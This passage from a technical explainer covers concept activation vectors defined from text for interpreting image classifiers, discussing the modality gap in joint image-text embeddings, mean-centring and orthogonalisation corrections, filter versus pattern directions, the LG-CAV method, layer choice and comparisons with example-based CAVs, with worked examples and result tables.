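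The narrow cone also affects the 0.9 rule for near-synonyms. For a large set of unit vectors, the average cosine similarity is about the squared length of their mean. At an average of 0.51, roughly half of each caption's squared length is common to all captions. If two phrases share that half, a cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to only 0.8 between the remaining parts, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. A threshold chosen for raw embeddings would need resetting for centred ones.

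Two studies from 2026 agree that a constant offset accounts for most of the gap, but not all of it. Sharma and Saxena (2026) examined 23 combinations of encoder and dataset in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, with encoders from the CLIP and SigLIP families. A single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text centres. But after they subtracted both centres, the distributions of images and texts still differed in 21 of the 23 cases.

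Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, help explain the remainder. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few learned features, on six joint models, including SigLIP 2. Most features responded to both images and text. A few very strong ones responded to only one of the two and behaved like constant biases. Other single-modality features varied from input to input, responding to things like awkward cropping in images or patterns of names in text. Removing all the single-modality features closed most of the gap without harming retrieval, whereas matching the means of the image and text embeddings left their distributions apart.

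Specialised joint models have the gap too. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) measures it in medical models as the distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding. Fitting the maps with BiomedCLIP therefore still requires a correction.

### When text can stand in for images

Despite the gap, text can sometimes replace images entirely. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) corrects classifiers that take a joint model's embeddings as input. The method lists the attributes of a group of images on which the classifier fails, generates many sentences with those attributes, and continues training the classifier on the sentences. Without using new images, this significantly improved performance on images with those attributes and had little effect on others.

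A constant offset would explain why this can work. Suppose a linear classifier scores a class with a weight vector $w$, and each sentence's embedding equals the matching image's embedding plus a fixed vector $g$. Each sentence's score is then its image's score plus $w \cdot g$, which is the same for every sentence, so the sentences rank in the same order as the images. But $w \cdot g$ usually differs between classes, so the class with the highest score may change. Dhimoïla and colleagues extend the argument to modality information that varies between inputs, and prove that removing it preserves rankings if visual and textual information are orthogonal.

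The result applies to classifiers built on the joint space. An ordinary target model also needs the linear map, which adds its own offset.

### Subtracting the means

The usual correction subtracts the mean text embedding from every text vector and the mean image embedding from every image vector. With $M$ reference texts and $N$ reference images,

$$\tilde{t} = t - \bar{t}, \qquad \tilde{u} = u - \bar{u}, \qquad \bar{t} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} t_j, \qquad \bar{u} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i .$$

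The probe images can serve as the reference images. The reference texts need to be chosen more carefully, because subtracting their mean removes whatever they have in common. If they are all facial attributes, for example, the subtraction removes the idea of a face. Tokas and colleagues therefore average over a large and varied set of words that is independent of their concept list. Using the same templates for the reference words and the concepts also makes sense, because the templates' effect then cancels.

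Subtracting only the text mean is enough for ranking images by a single concept. Tokas and colleagues point out that the image mean then adds the same amount to the concept's score on every image, so the ranking doesn't change. That amount differs between concepts, so anyone comparing two concepts on the same image should subtract the image mean too.

Sharma and Saxena compared full mean-centring with narrower corrections. Full centring raised classification accuracy by 2.47 percentage points on average, while subtracting only the offset along the dominant direction lowered it by 2.06 points. Full centring slightly reduced performance in text-to-image and image-to-text search. These results favour full centring for concept scores, although none of the tests involved directional derivatives.

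### What the offset does to a directional derivative

The effect on CAVs follows from the affine map $H$ into the target model's space, written here as $H(t) = At + b$. An exact least-squares fit sends the mean image embedding to the mean activation vector $\bar{a}$, so $b = \bar{a} - A\bar{u}$. Substituting this gives

$$H(t) = A(t - \bar{t}) + \left[ A(\bar{t} - \bar{u}) + \bar{a} \right].$$

Only the first term depends on the concept. The bracket contains two errors that are the same for every phrase. $A(\bar{t} - \bar{u})$ is the modality gap after mapping, and $\bar{a}$ comes from the map's constant term. Even a joint model with no modality gap would leave $\bar{a}$ in every CAV.

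At the last layer before the output, the bracket therefore adds one fixed number to the directional derivative of every concept for a given class. Suppose the true values for two concepts are 0.02 and −0.01, and the offset adds 0.30:

| | True derivative | With the offset |
|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Concept B | −0.01 | 0.29 |

Concept A still ranks above concept B, but concept B has the wrong sign. It lowers the class output but appears to raise it almost as much as concept A does. Both concepts would get a TCAV score of 1.

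The added number also differs between classes, because the part due to $\bar{a}$ equals the class's average logit over the probe images minus the class's bias term. An analyst who uses uncorrected CAVs to test whether "striped" matters more for zebras than for tigers may therefore get the wrong answer, even though the ranking of concepts within each class is right. In earlier layers, the error also varies from image to image because the gradient does.

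The formula Nicolson and colleagues give for their CAVs does not subtract a mean. They ranked concepts within one class at the last layer, and a constant offset would not change that ranking. However, the signs of the derivatives would not be safe to interpret without correcting the offset.

Subtracting the mean text embedding and omitting the constant term removes the offset and gives the CAV $v = A(t - \bar{t})$. Equivalently, one can map both embeddings and take the difference, $H(t) - H(\bar{t})$. A neutral phrase can replace the mean. For example, subtracting the mapped embedding of "a photo of an object" from that of "a photo of a striped object" also removes the offset. The neutral phrase then plays a similar role to the negative images in an example-based CAV.

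Subtracting a constant does not remove text-only features that vary from phrase to phrase. If these features added 0.01 to concept A's derivative and 0.05 to concept B's, the corrected values would be 0.03 and 0.04, in the wrong order. Small differences between concepts are therefore not very reliable, even after centring.

Rescaling can also change the ranking. Analysts usually scale a CAV to length one, which divides its derivative by the vector's length. If the two uncorrected CAVs in the example had lengths of 1.2 and 1.0, their derivatives would become 0.27 and 0.29, and concept B would rank first. Sharma and Saxena measured a similar problem in searches between images and text. Deleting the dominant direction from the embeddings lowered mean recall, the average share of queries that found the right match, by 0.071. Rescaling every vector to length one afterward increased the drop to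 0.143. For CAVs, the subtraction should come before the rescaling. Rescaling a corrected CAV can still change the ranking but not the sign of a derivative, and it makes the derivatives comparable as responses to steps of equal length.

### Concepts that overlap

Centring removes what all text vectors share, but the vectors for two particular concepts may still overlap. For example, Tokas and colleagues say that a joint model may assign similar vectors to "baldness" and "male".

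Suppose the vectors for "bald" and "male" have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.6, and that a class output responds only to the "male" direction, with a derivative of 0.5. The derivative for "bald" is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, although baldness itself has no effect. The simplest correction subtracts from "bald" its component along "male". The resulting vector is at right angles to "male", so its derivative is 0. The order matters, because subtracting from "male" its component along "bald" would leave the derivative for "bald" at 0.3.

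Löwdin orthogonalisation, which Tokas and colleagues use, treats all concepts alike. Put the centred concept vectors into the columns of a matrix $V$ and compute

$$V^* = V S^{-1/2}, \qquad S = V^\top V .$$

The matrix $S$ contains the dot products between the concepts. The columns of $V^*$ have length one, are at right angles to each other, and are as close to the original vectors as these conditions allow. In the example, the new vector for "bald" is about 1.19 times the old one minus 0.40 times the vector for "male". The derivative for "bald" is now 0.16, and the derivative for "male" falls from 0.50 to 0.47. The method divides the shared part equally between the two concepts, so about half of the false effect of baldness remains.

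The method can't handle more concepts than the joint space has dimensions, which excludes a list of 5,000 report sentences. It also fails if the analyst centres the vectors with the mean of the concept list itself, because the vectors then add up to zero and $S^{-1/2}$ does not exist. Vectors at right angles in the joint space generally don't stay at right angles after the map $A$, so an analyst who wants separate CAVs should orthogonalise them in the target model's space.

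The greater risk is that orthogonalisation may remove overlap that is part of what the words mean. Zebras are striped, so the vectors for "zebra" and "striped" ought to be similar. If both words are on the list, orthogonalisation removes some of what their vectors share, which weakens a test of whether the class "zebra" depends on stripes. Each concept's vector also depends on the rest of the list, so adding one word can change the result for another. Orthogonalising near-synonyms leaves mainly the small difference between them, so Tokas and colleagues advise against putting both "dog" and "canine" on a list.

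Their own tests had mixed results. The table gives the rank correlation between their method's concept scores and reference scores for a ResNet-18, using each of four joint models.

| Joint model and images | Neither step | Centring only | Orthogonalising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, faces | 0.525 | 0.526 | 0.613 | 0.615 |
| CLIP, faces | 0.409 | 0.371 | 0.257 | 0.237 |
| OpenCLIP-H, faces | 0.186 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 0.354 |
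| Perception, faces | 0.544 | 0.573 | 0.544 | 0.498 |
| SigLIP, scenes | 0.274 | 0.300 | 0.318 | 0.315 |
| CLIP, scenes | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.309 | 0.322 |
| OpenCLIP-H, scenes | 0.156 | 0.197 | 0.172 | 0.180 |
| Perception, scenes | 0.192 | 0.245 | 0.226 | 0.223 |

Centring alone (here, subtracting the text mean) improved scores in seven of the eight rows. Adding orthogonalisation improved scores in three rows and lowered them in five, with the largest loss for CLIP on faces. The scores come from hiding image regions rather than from directional derivatives, so they are only indirect evidence about CAVs. They still support centring by default and orthogonalising only for a specific reason, such as a suspicion that "bald" is picking up "male". In that case, the analyst can subtract only the suspected concept and report the derivative before and after.

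## Obtaining a direction inside the target model

After correcting the text vector, an analyst can obtain a direction by mapping the target model's activations into the joint space, mapping the text vector into the target model's space, or fitting a direction to the joint model's scores. The resulting directions can differ enough to change the outcome of a sensitivity test.

In the formulas below, $a = f(x)$ is the target model's activation vector for an image, $u$ is the joint model's embedding of the same image, and $t$ is the text vector minus the mean text embedding.

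### Mapping the activations

Moayeri and colleagues map the activations into CLIP's space and take their cosine similarity with the text vector. Without the division by the vectors' lengths, the concept's score for an image is

$$t \cdot (W^\top a + b) = (Wt) \cdot a + t \cdot b .$$

The last term is the same for every image, so the score rises and falls with the dot product of $Wt$ and the original activations. For a ResNet-50, $Wt$ has 2,048 entries and lies in the classifier's own space. The comparison in CLIP's space therefore amounts to measuring the classifier's activations along one fixed direction.

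Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the mapped vector. Because this length varies from image to image, no single direction reproduces the score exactly. The divisor is the same for all concepts on a given image, so it doesn't affect which concept scores highest, but it can change how images rank for a given concept.

The vector $Wt$ is a filter direction, the direction whose dot product with the activations best estimates the concept's score. The weight vector of a linear classifier, which Kim and colleagues use as their CAV, is also a filter direction.

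### Mapping the text

Nicolson and colleagues fit the map $H$ from the joint space into the target model's space and apply it to the description. With the offsets removed, as in the previous section, the CAV is $At$, where $A$ is the matrix in $H$. Because $A$ comes from a regression that predicts activations from embeddings, $At$ estimates how the activations change when the embedding moves along $t$. The CAV is therefore a kind of pattern direction, meaning a direction in which activations move when the concept becomes stronger.

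For a given pair of models, $W$ and $A$ have the same shape, 2,048 rows by 512 columns in the ResNet-50 example. Multiplying $t$ by either gives a vector of the right length, so a program that uses the wrong one will run without an error. Some recent work fits both. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, for instance, learns an affine map from the vision model to CLIP and another back.

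### Matching the scores

Huang and colleagues do without the map and fit each concept's direction to the joint model's scores on the probe images. The simplest version of such a fit is an ordinary linear regression with weights $w$ and a constant $c$:

$$\min_{w,\,c} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( w \cdot a_i + c - t \cdot u_i \right)^2 .$$

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) fits its CAVs with this kind of regression. Huang and colleagues' LG-CAV method uses a different loss and several additions.

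### What the covariances show

The following comparison is a derivation from the standard least-squares solutions, not an experimental finding. Let $\Sigma_{aa}$ hold the covariances among the activations over the probe images, $\Sigma_{uu}$ those among the coordinates of the joint embedding, and $\Sigma_{au}$ those between the two. An exact fit gives

$$W = \Sigma_{aa}^{-1} \Sigma_{au}, \qquad A = \Sigma_{au} \Sigma_{uu}^{-1} .$$

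Write $s = t \cdot u$ for the joint model's score. Its covariance with the activations is $\mathrm{Cov}(a, s) = \Sigma_{au} t$, and the two directions become

$$Wt = \Sigma_{aa}^{-1}\, \mathrm{Cov}(a, s), \qquad At = \Sigma_{au} \Sigma_{uu}^{-1} t .$$

$Wt$ and $At$ both start from the covariances between activations and embeddings, but they correct for different correlations. The factor $\Sigma_{aa}^{-1}$ in $Wt$ accounts for correlations among the activations. It can give a large weight to an activation unrelated to the concept if that activation helps cancel noise in another. $At$ lacks this factor and corrects only for correlations within the joint space.

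The regression on scores has the solution $w = \Sigma_{aa}^{-1}\, \mathrm{Cov}(a, s)$, which equals $Wt$, and its constant is $t \cdot b$. So plain least squares on the scores gives the same direction as mapping the activations, if both fits use the same images and embeddings. The directions are also the same when both fits include the same ridge penalty, a term that discourages large weights.

This equality means that a least-squares map into the joint space is already the best possible for every text vector at once, so a separate plain regression for "striped" would gain nothing. Huang and colleagues argue that a linear map is worse than LG-CAV because it isn't optimised for each concept, but any improvement over this map has to come from other choices, such as the probe images, the loss or the use of labelled examples. However, they describe the method of Moayeri and colleagues as mapping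 CLIP's features into the target model, and the equality doesn't hold for that map.

### Filters and patterns in brain recordings

Researchers who analyse brain recordings encountered this difference years earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) considers a surgeon who wants to know which tissue supports a mental function. A classifier trained on the recordings can detect the function reliably yet give large weights to sensors that don't pick it up at all, so a surgeon who relied on the weights could cut in the wrong place.

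They distinguish a backward model, which extracts a signal from the data, from a forward model, which describes how the signal appears in the data. For a single filter $w$ that produces the score $\hat{s} = w \cdot a$, the corresponding pattern is

$$p = \frac{\Sigma_{aa} w}{w^\top \Sigma_{aa} w} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, \hat{s})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})} .$$

The formula gives the average change in each activation when the extracted score rises by one. If $w$ comes from least squares, $\mathrm{Cov}(a, \hat{s})$ equals $\mathrm{Cov}(a, s)$, so the analyst can compute the pattern's direction from the original scores without fitting the filter. The filter and the pattern point the same way when the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Haufe and colleagues say that brain measurements are hardly ever uncorrelated. A network's activations are usually correlated too.

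One of their examples has two channels and two classes. The classes differ only in the first channel, which has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, compared with 0.04 for the second. Because the noise in the two channels is correlated, the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class. The pattern formula turns the weights (1, 2) into the direction (1, 0), which correctly assigns the class difference to the first channel alone.

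### A worked example

An even simpler case shows the effect on a directional derivative. Let the concept $s$ and a distractor $n$ be independent, each with variance 1. The target model has two activations, $a_1 = s + n$ and $a_2 = n$, and the joint model's score equals $s$. Haufe and colleagues use the same two channels and give a heartbeat as a possible distractor. Their example does not include the class outputs below.

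The covariances are

$$\Sigma_{aa} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(a, s) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{aa}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The filter is $\Sigma_{aa}^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(a, s) = (1, -1)$. It recovers the concept exactly, since $a_1 - a_2 = s$. The pattern is $(1, 0)$, because raising $s$ changes the first activation but not the second.

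Suppose a class output equals $a_1 + a_2$. Its gradient is (1, 1), so its derivative is 1 − 1 = 0 along the filter and 1 along the pattern. The output also equals $s + 2n$, so raising $s$ by 1 while $n$ stays fixed raises the output by 1. The derivative along the pattern therefore correctly measures the output's sensitivity to $s$.

The filter gives 0 because a step along it changes the distractor too. Moving the activations by (1, −1) means that $n$ falls by 1 and $s$ rises by 2. The output gains 2 from the concept and loses 2 from the distractor. Other class outputs lead to other errors:

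| Class output | In terms of $s$ and $n$ | True effect of $s$ | Derivative along the filter | Derivative along the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1 + a_2$ | $s + 2n$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $a_2$ | $n$ | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| $a_1 + 2a_2$ | $s + 3n$ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| $a_1 - a_2$ | $s$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The output $a_2$ doesn't depend on the concept, but its derivative along the filter is negative, as if the concept lowered it. For $a_1 + 2a_2$, the derivative along the filter has the wrong sign. Refitting the CAV many times, as Kim and colleagues do, would not reveal either error, because every fit would produce nearly the same filter and therefore nearly the same wrong derivatives.

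A ridge penalty moves the fitted direction towards the pattern. With $\lambda$ added to the diagonal of $\Sigma_{aa}$, the fitted direction is proportional to $(1, -1/(1+\lambda))$. At $\lambda = 1$ this is (1, −0.5), and the derivative for $a_1 + a_2$ is 0.5. Changing $\lambda$ can give the derivative any value between 0 and 1, although analysts usually choose $\lambda$ to improve prediction. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect. If the fit starts from zero, its first step points along $\mathrm{Cov}(a, s)$, the pattern, and later steps turn the direction towards the filter.

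The example suggests another reason Moayeri and colleagues had less success mapping text into the target model than mapping activations into the joint space. They wanted to score images, which is what a filter is for. In the example, reading the activations along the pattern gives $s + n$, whose correlation with the concept is only 0.71, even though the pattern is exactly right for sensitivity. The score $s$ also explains only a third of the total variance of the two activations. A low R² for the map from the joint space to the target model therefore doesn't by itself show that the map's directions are wrong.

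### Tests on CAVs from images

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction between filters and patterns to CAVs in *Navigating Neural Space*. They used a regression that predicts the activations from the concept labels, in place of the usual classifier weights. With binary labels, this gives the mean activation with the concept minus the mean without it, the same difference that *ConEx* uses. They worked with labelled images, so their results compare filters with patterns but don't assess the quality of text.

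To compare each CAV with a known direction, they made versions of the same picture with and without a concept. They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset, brightened 20% of the images in one class of a hand X-ray dataset, and generated images of artificial birds with interchangeable parts. The difference between the two versions' activations is the true direction for that picture. The pattern had a higher cosine similarity with the true direction than the filter did in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, on all three datasets. The filter was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

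Pahde and colleagues also used the birds to test sensitivity. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a particular wing, and the other parts varied at random, so a classifier had to use the defining part. A correct CAV should then give a TCAV score far from 0.5, which they take to mean no effect. For a VGG16 and an EfficientNet-B0, patterns gave the most extreme score possible, while filters from four kinds of linear classifier gave less extreme scores. For wings in the VGG16, noise in the filter made the sensitivity negative when the true sensitivity was positive. For a ResNet-18, every method gave the most extreme score possible.

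These conditions favour patterns, because inserting a concept into an image independently of everything else matches the assumption behind the worked example. The results are still good evidence for using a pattern to measure sensitivity. Pahde and colleagues recommend a filter for detecting a concept, as in concept bottleneck models.

Methods for testing sensitivity have often used filters anyway. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes one such method, RCAV, which moves the activations along the filter of a concept detector, measures the change in the class's probability, and compares it with the change for random directions. A wrong derivative like the ones in the table could pass such a test because it could still differ significantly from the derivatives for random directions.

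### Getting a pattern from text

Text-defined directions that start as filters are easy to convert. The analyst scores the probe images with the joint model and computes the covariance of each activation with the score:

$$p_s = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)} .$$

This needs no linear map or matrix inverse. The analyst can instead convert an already fitted direction, such as an LG-CAV, by multiplying it by $\Sigma_{aa}$, as in Haufe and colleagues' formula. The conversion doesn't correct a filter that measures the wrong property. If the joint model's score for "rusty" mostly follows the colour brown, the pattern will show how the activations change with brown.

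The pattern $p_s$ is proportional to $\Sigma_{au} t$, whereas mapping the text gives $\Sigma_{au} \Sigma_{uu}^{-1} t$. These point the same way only if $\Sigma_{uu}$ leaves the direction of $t$ unchanged, for example when the joint embedding's coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Otherwise, accompanying concepts contribute differently to the two directions.

Suppose that $s$ and $n$ in the worked example have a correlation of 0.5, as stripes and grass might in pictures of zebras. The pattern of the score is (1.5, 0.5), because the distractor tends to rise with the concept. The derivative of the output $a_1 + a_2$ along this pattern is 2, although raising $s$ alone adds only 1. If the joint embedding has separate coordinates for $s$ and $n$, and the text vector is (1, 0), then mapping the text gives (1, 0) and the right derivative, because the regression that produces $A$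 holds $n$ fixed. If the joint embedding doesn't represent $n$, the regression can't hold it fixed, and mapping the text also gives (1.5, 0.5).

This is an advantage of mapping the text, but the factor $\Sigma_{uu}^{-1}$ amplifies directions in which image embeddings hardly vary, and the probe images provide little information about what the activations do there. A text vector may have a substantial component in such directions, since some features respond only to text. The pattern of the score gives these directions little weight. Computing both vectors takes little compute, and a large difference between their derivatives suggests that accompanying concepts or text-specific features affect the result.

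A third possibility is to fit the activations to several concepts' scores at once. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) does something close to this. A language model proposes 25 visual concepts for each class, and CLIP scores regions of the images against "a photo of" each one. The method keeps these scores fixed and looks for the vectors that best reconstruct the classifier's activations from them. In such a regression, each concept's vector describes how the activations change when its score rises and the other scores stay the same. This removes the influence of grass from the vector for stripes only if grass is one of the listed concepts.

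### LG-CAV step by step

LG-CAV trains a CAV for one concept while keeping both models frozen. Huang and colleagues first choose probe images by using the joint model to score a large pool of images against the concept's description, then keeping equal numbers of the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. In their tests of CAV quality, they used 1,000 probe images per concept, drawn from ImageNet and from images of other concepts in Broden, a dataset with labels for visual concepts. Selecting images this way produced better CAVs than using random images. Adding more images improved CAV quality until it levelled off.

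Choosing images by their scores changes the length of the least-squares filter but not its direction if the average activations change linearly with the score and their remaining variation is the same at every score. Real data may not meet these conditions. For example, the lowest-scoring images for "striped" may also share large areas of plain sky, and the CAV could then partly contrast stripes with sky. Looking through these images is a quick way to check for this.

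The regression can also have too few images to determine a single direction. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations in its last layer, so a plain regression on 1,000 images has more unknowns than equations. Many directions can then match the scores exactly, and which one the fit returns depends on the starting point and the optimiser. A ResNet-18 doesn't have this problem with 1,000 images because its last layer has only 512 activations.

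The fit itself compares cosine similarities. For probe images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the CAV $v$, the basic loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( \cos(v, f(x_i)) - \cos(t, u(x_i)) \big)^2 .$$

Huang and colleagues chose cosine similarity because it ignores the lengths of the vectors, which differ greatly between models. They also note that the scores are more informative than yes-or-no labels because they measure how strongly each image shows the concept. In their experiments on CAV quality, they adjusted $v$ by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 for ten passes, which may be too few for $v$ to reach the best filter.

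The basic loss worked worse than an ordinary CAV from a few labelled images, because cosine similarities in the two models have different ranges. Gaussian alignment corrects this. It takes the cosine similarity between the target model's activations for each pair of probe images and computes the mean $\mu_{\text{target}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{target}}$. It does the same for the joint model's image-text scores, which gives $\mu_{\text{joint}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{joint}}$, and converts every score $q$ to

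$$\tilde{q} = \frac{q - \mu_{\text{joint}}}{\sigma_{\text{joint}}} \, \sigma_{\text{target}} + \mu_{\text{target}} .$$

Suppose the image-text scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the similarities in the target model have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. An image that scores 0.25 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so its new score is 0.60 + 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.85. This rescaling doesn't change the order of the images.

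This conversion affects the direction LG-CAV finds because a cosine similarity has no constant and doesn't depend on the length of $v$, so training can match a different range of scores only by changing the direction of $v$. In a plain regression, the direction would stay the same, since stretching the scores would only lengthen the weight vector and shifting them would only change the constant.

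Matching the converted scores also gives $v$ a component along the probe images' mean activation, about as large as an ordinary image has. The last-layer activations of a ResNet are never negative, so two images always have a cosine similarity of at least 0, and $\mu_{\text{target}}$ is usually well above 0. $v$ must have that similarity with the probe images on average, which requires the component. Most concepts' CAVs will share much of it, and it adds a similar amount to their derivatives for a given class. The previous section described the same problem for mapped text with a constant term. Subtracting the LG-CAV of a neutral phrase such as "a photo of an object" should remove most of the shared component. Converting the CAV to a pattern should too, because the conversion uses only covariances.

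Prompt ensembling averages the description's embedding over many templates, as Moayeri and colleagues do.

The last addition gives some probe images more weight than others. For a set $P$ of labelled images that show the concept, the method takes a probe image's cosine similarity with each of them in the target model and computes the standard deviation, $d(x)$. The weight is

$$\omega(x_i) = N \, \frac{e^{-d(x_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-d(x_j)}} ,$$

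which averages 1 over the probe images and multiplies each image's squared error in the loss. Huang and colleagues reason that a low deviation indicates a more stable representation of the concept. However, a probe image that is equally unlike all the labelled images also has a low deviation, so the weight rewards consistency and not resemblance. It is also a mild correction. An image with a deviation of 0.05 gets only about 11% more weight than one with a deviation of 0.15.

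When labelled images are available, Huang and colleagues also add the ordinary classification loss for separating images with the concept from images without it. The parts of the method therefore differ in what they need:

| Part of LG-CAV | What it uses | Labelled images of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing probe images | Joint model's scores on a pool of images | No |
| Matching cosine scores | Both models and the probe images | No |
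| Gaussian alignment | Both models and the probe images | No |
| Prompt ensembling | Several versions of the text | No |
| Reweighting probe images | Similarities with positive examples | Yes, positives |
| Classification loss | Positive and negative examples | Yes, both |

The published tests of CAV quality used all six parts of the method, with ten positive and ten negative images per concept, and the full method scored higher than CAVs built from those labelled images alone. The description contributes much to the result, but the CAV also depends on the labelled images. Huang and colleagues left out the reweighting and the classification loss in their experiments on correcting classifiers, where they had no labelled positives. An analyst with only a description has to use this shorter version.

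### Choosing the layer

Most work with text-defined directions uses the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. This layer is convenient for sensitivity tests mainly because the logit is linear in its activations, so the derivative is the same for every image. Nicolson and colleagues point out that after fitting the maps they need no images to test a new concept. Their program feeds the classifier an array of zeros to obtain the gradient, and any other input would give the same result. The gradient of a class's probability, unlike that of its logit, varies between images even at this layer, because the probability also depends on the other classes' logits.

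The penultimate layer is also small. One layer group earlier, a ResNet-50 produces a 14 by 14 grid with 1,024 channels, or 200,704 activations. A linear map from there into CLIP's space would have 200,705 unknowns for each output coordinate. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would provide about six images per unknown, compared with 625 at the penultimate layer. Averaging each channel over the grid leaves only 1,024 activations, but the map then can't use where things are in the picture. The pattern of a score is easier to obtain in such a layer because it needs only one covariance per activation.

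Huang and colleagues tested LG-CAV at one intermediate layer in each of three networks. They measured the percentage of test images that a CAV correctly classified as having or lacking the concept. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Network | CAV from labelled images, last layer | Same, intermediate layer | LG-CAV, last layer | Same, intermediate layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.92 | 64.68 | 77.45 | 70.99 |
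| DenseNet-121 | 72.46 | 66.96 | 79.07 | 72.31 |
| ViT-B | 65.35 | 56.04 | 70.52 | 60.84 |

Both kinds of CAV were less accurate at the intermediate layer than at the last layer. LG-CAV's advantage was about 5 to 6 points at the intermediate layer and about 5 to 9 at the last. So the joint model's scores remain useful further inside a network, but the concepts in this dataset are harder to read from those activations with a linear method.

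The average cosine similarity between a CAV and the gradient of a related class fell much further, from 24.58% to 1.40% for LG-CAV in the ResNet-18. This drop overstates the loss of quality, because the intermediate layer has many more activations and vectors in higher-dimensional spaces tend to have smaller cosine similarities. The similarity for the CAV from labelled images fell by a similar factor, from 6.20% to 0.29%.

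For some concepts, an earlier layer is a better choice than the last one. Pahde and colleagues note that networks learn simple concepts such as colours and edges in earlier layers and more abstract ones nearer the output. A classifier may use stripes early on to recognise a zebra and then keep little information about them beyond "zebra" itself. A test at the last layer could miss that use of stripes, or return a high derivative only because the description's direction overlaps with the direction for zebras.

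At an earlier layer, the gradient depends on the input, so testing requires images again, but TCAV scores can also fall between 0 and 1. Nicolson and colleagues tested only the penultimate layer and left other layers to future work. Huang and colleagues report results for intermediate layers, but those CAVs used labelled examples as well as descriptions, so the results don't show how well a description alone would work there.

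## How well text-defined directions match example-based ones

A text-defined direction replaces a CAV fitted to labelled images, and the two can match in four ways. The angle between the vectors may be small. They may rank the same images high. They may give the same directional derivatives, and so the same conclusions about which classes are sensitive to the concept. Or they may have the same effect in steering, where an analyst adds the vector to the activations and runs the rest of the network.

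Agreement in one of these respects doesn't guarantee agreement in the others. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations with variances of 100 and 1, and a class output has the gradient (1, −1). The text-defined direction is (0.32, 0.95), and the derivative of the class output along it is −0.63. The table compares this direction with two possible example-based CAVs.

| Example-based CAV | Cosine similarity with the text-defined direction | Correlation between the two sets of image scores | Derivative along the CAV |
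|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.32 | 0.96 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.95 | 0.29 | −1 |

The CAV (1, 0) ranks images almost exactly as the text-defined direction does, because the first activation varies so much that it dominates both scores. But the two directions are about 72 degrees apart, and their derivatives have opposite signs. The CAV (0, 1) is only 18 degrees from the text-defined direction and its derivative has the same sign, but it ranks images quite differently.

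At the penultimate layer, moving the activations along a CAV changes each logit by the distance moved times the derivative. Equal derivatives therefore mean equal steering effects on the logits. In earlier layers, the effect may not be proportional to the distance moved.

The main experiments on ordinary image classifiers test how well text-defined directions rank images and, less directly, whether they give sensible class sensitivities. The evidence on angles and steering comes from models that process both images and text.

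### Recognising classes and attributes

Moayeri and colleagues tested text vectors as detectors by running zero-shot classification on each model's mapped activations. On a task with 17 broad classes that group finer ImageNet classes, vision transformers trained on ImageNet without labels reached 85% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. In a few cases, a model beat the CLIP model that supplied the text vectors, although CLIP had about three times as many parameters.

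A second test used RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet pictures in ten classes with labels for 28 attributes. Each image's score for an attribute was the cosine similarity between the attribute's text vector and the image's mapped ResNet-50 activations. The mean AUROC was 0.80. AUROC is the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. AUROC was highest for parts of objects, where it was nearly perfect, and lowest for colours.

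The test is easier than it looks because the attributes in RIVAL10 are closely tied to the classes. A linear classifier given only the true attribute labels predicts the correct class 94.5% of the time. A text vector for "wheels" that actually detected cars and trucks would therefore get a high AUROC. Computing the AUROC within one class would remove this advantage, if only some images in the class have the attribute.

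Moayeri and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the 28 similarity scores, which predicted the correct class 93.8% of the time. This is weaker support than it seems because the ResNet-50 had already learned to separate ImageNet classes. Using 28 arbitrary directions in its activations might have worked nearly as well.

The results show that text vectors detect the named concepts far better than chance, even in models trained without captions. But neither test includes CAVs fitted to labelled images of the same classes or attributes, so the results don't show how much accuracy a user loses by not collecting images.

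### The comparison on Broden

Huang and colleagues compared LG-CAV with example-based CAVs. They started from Broden, which has 63,305 images for 1,197 visual concepts, and kept only the images labelled with a single concept. That left 17,746 images and 468 concepts, or about 38 images per concept. For each concept, they trained on ten positive and ten negative images and tested on the rest.

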